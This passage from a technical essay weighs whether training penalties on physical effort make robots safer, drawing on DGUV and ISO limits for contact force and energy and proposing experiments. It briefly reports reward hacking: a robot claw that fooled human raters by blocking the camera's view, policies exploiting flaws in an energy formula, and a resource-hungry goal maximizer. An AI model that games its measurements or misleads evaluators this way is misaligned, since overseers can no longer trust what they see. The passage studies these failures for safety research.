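|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No higher allowance | 0.03 J |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 0.5 J |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 1.6 J |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N | 1.9 J |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 2.4 J |

By this estimate, the abdomen can absorb about 85 times as much energy as the face before the force reaches its limit, so harm depends heavily on which part of the body is hit. DGUV wants workplaces laid out to prevent any contact with the head.

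The same spring model gives a speed limit. A part of mass m moving at speed v reaches a peak force of v√(mk). If the moving part of an arm weighs 2 kg, the limit for contact with a hand is 0.72 m/s. A workpiece that brings the total to 10 kg lowers the limit to 0.32 m/s. DGUV therefore advises keeping loads low, and considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this way of working.

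These energies are small compared with the energy used in ordinary movement. By Deniz and colleagues' power model, the real G1 arm used 72 joules per reach, so a bump at the hand's limit would carry about 0.7% as much energy as one reach. A policy could therefore cut its total effort by a fifth and still hit a hand harder than before.

Sharp objects need a separate limit on pressure. For the back of the hand, the limit when clamping is about 190 newtons per square centimetre. A tool tip that touches a tenth of a square centimetre reaches it with 19 newtons, far below the 140-newton limit on force. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked in *Control Design's Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether an application is acceptable if a "wimpy" robot handles a knife. According to a technical report on contact measurements, described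 in *StandICT.eu's Industrial robots and robot systems*, a robot with force limiting is one component of an application and is not safe "out of the box".

The limits are provisional, and in 2016 ISO expected them to change in later editions. According to DGUV, the force limits come from a review of 180 publications and aim to keep any injury below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people that measured when pressure starts to hurt. DGUV took the third quartile, so about three quarters of the people tested had begun to feel pain at or below the limit.

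ISO 10218-2 excludes household robots and service robots in places open to the public, and it does not cover the hazards of a robot arm moving around on a mobile platform. Most of the walking robots and home assistants that engineers train with effort penalties would fall outside it, although ISO wrote in 2016 that the principles of its supplement could be useful for other kinds of robot.

### A penalty in training and a limit in the machine

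An effort penalty applies only during training, so the finished policy may still command any torque the motors can deliver in situations unlike those it was trained on. A limit in the motor controller applies to every command.

DGUV requires limits on a robot's force and speed to work as safety functions, meaning that the robot monitors its force or torque, its speed and, normally, its position with control circuits that keep working if any single part fails. When measuring contact forces, the tester must either switch off any limit that is not a safety function or assume the worst case, such as the greatest possible force and speed. Under this rule, the tester could not rely on a policy having learned to move gently, and would have to assume that the arm moves as fast and pushes as hard as its monitored limits allow.

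A legged robot may need a brief burst of high torque to catch itself, so a hardware limit low enough to make every kick harmless could make it fall on someone. A force limit also doesn't protect everything, since pushing the glass off the table takes 0.88 newtons, less than a hundredth of the force allowed on a clamped hand.

A limit and an effort penalty can work together. The limit bounds the worst contact, and the penalty can make ordinary movement gentler than the limit requires, so the robot triggers fewer emergency stops. But an engineer who relies on the penalty alone has only statistical evidence of the policy's behavior from earlier tests.

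### Whether low effort means low harm

Robot experiments support the idea that a cost on physical effort reduces harm from violent movement. Kordos and colleagues' Go2 robot completed more obstacle courses when it trained with an energy cost, and the fastest policies that Mahankali and colleagues trained without one looked too dangerous to try on the robot. There is little robot evidence on harm that takes little force, and it points against a safety benefit. A penalty on mechanical power does not apply to a crushing grip held still, and one of Peri and colleagues' low-torque policies made the robot drag two of its feet.

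An experiment could separate the two kinds of harm. Researchers would give an arm a few dozen household tasks, half with a clear direct path and half with a direct path that runs through something fragile or an artificial hand with force sensors. They would train a dozen policies at each of several effort weights, require the same minimum success rate of all of them, and count the breakages and the contacts above the DGUV limits.

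If an effort penalty makes an agent safer in general, damage should fall as the penalty's weight rises, both where the path is clear and where the path of least effort runs through the obstacle. If the penalty only discourages violent motion, damage should fall in the first case and rise in the second. A third group of policies should train with a direct penalty on contact force. If they cause less damage at the same success rate, the effort penalty is a poor substitute for measuring contact.

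### Whether the meter can be trusted

A cost on physical effort can restrain an agent only if the measurement of effort stays accurate while training pushes the measured value down. Nai and colleagues' work with the Go1 robot shows the risk, because policies that saved more energy according to the formula tended to save less on the real robot. Measuring battery current avoids errors in the formula but still misses any work the robot shifts to someone else.

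People who judge a robot's behavior can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched videos of a robot claw, filmed from a single angle, and judged which attempts came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but they could do so only because someone had noticed the trick.

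Agents that aim for a target also depend on their measurements. The guarantee that Dima and colleagues prove assumes that the agent already has a correct model of how its actions change the world. If the model is wrong, the agent could miss its target even when the model predicts that it will meet it.

To test whether an effort penalty measures effort accurately, researchers would need a second measure that training never uses. It would combine the robot's battery current, the electricity that every other machine in the room draws, and an estimate of people's work from motion capture. Researchers would then train a policy in stages and compare the two measures after each stage. If both fall together, the penalty is a sound measure of effort for that task. If the penalty keeps falling while the second measure levels off or rises, the policy is exploiting flaws in the penalty or shifting effort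 to other machines or people. The test should include people who are free to help the robot, since a robot alone in a laboratory cannot shift work to anyone.

### Whether the cost still binds when the task is valuable

Critics who doubt that an effort penalty makes an agent safer have the stronger case when the penalty's weight is fixed. Multiplying the task reward by 100 then has the same effect as dividing the effort weight by 100, so a weight that keeps a robot gentle on a routine errand may be negligible on an urgent one with a much larger reward.

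Requiring a minimum success rate avoids this problem but sets no upper limit on effort, and the Minitaur's effort rose steeply at speeds above those it was trained on. If the required rate is close to certainty, the agent may behave like Taylor et al.'s paperclip maker, which uses all its resources to make sure it has met its goal. An effort cap does not weaken as the task reward grows, provided the training method can raise the weight on effort far enough. In the studies so far, however, caps hold only on average, so individual runs can exceed them.

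Researchers could settle this by training an arm on a task with a forceful shortcut, such as breaking through a light barrier to reach a target sooner. They would multiply the task reward by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 under each of three conditions: a fixed effort weight, an effort cap, and a fixed effort weight combined with a torque limit in the motor controller. Breaking the barrier should take more energy than the cap allows and more torque than the controller permits, so that either limit would prevent it.

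If the critics are right, the arm with only a fixed weight on effort will go around the barrier at first and break through it once the reward is large enough. If it still goes around at 1,000 times the original reward, the effort penalty is more robust than the algebra suggests, at least for tasks of this kind. The results should include the worst episode as well as the average, because an arm can meet a cap on average effort by using little effort most of the time and occasionally breaking the barrier.
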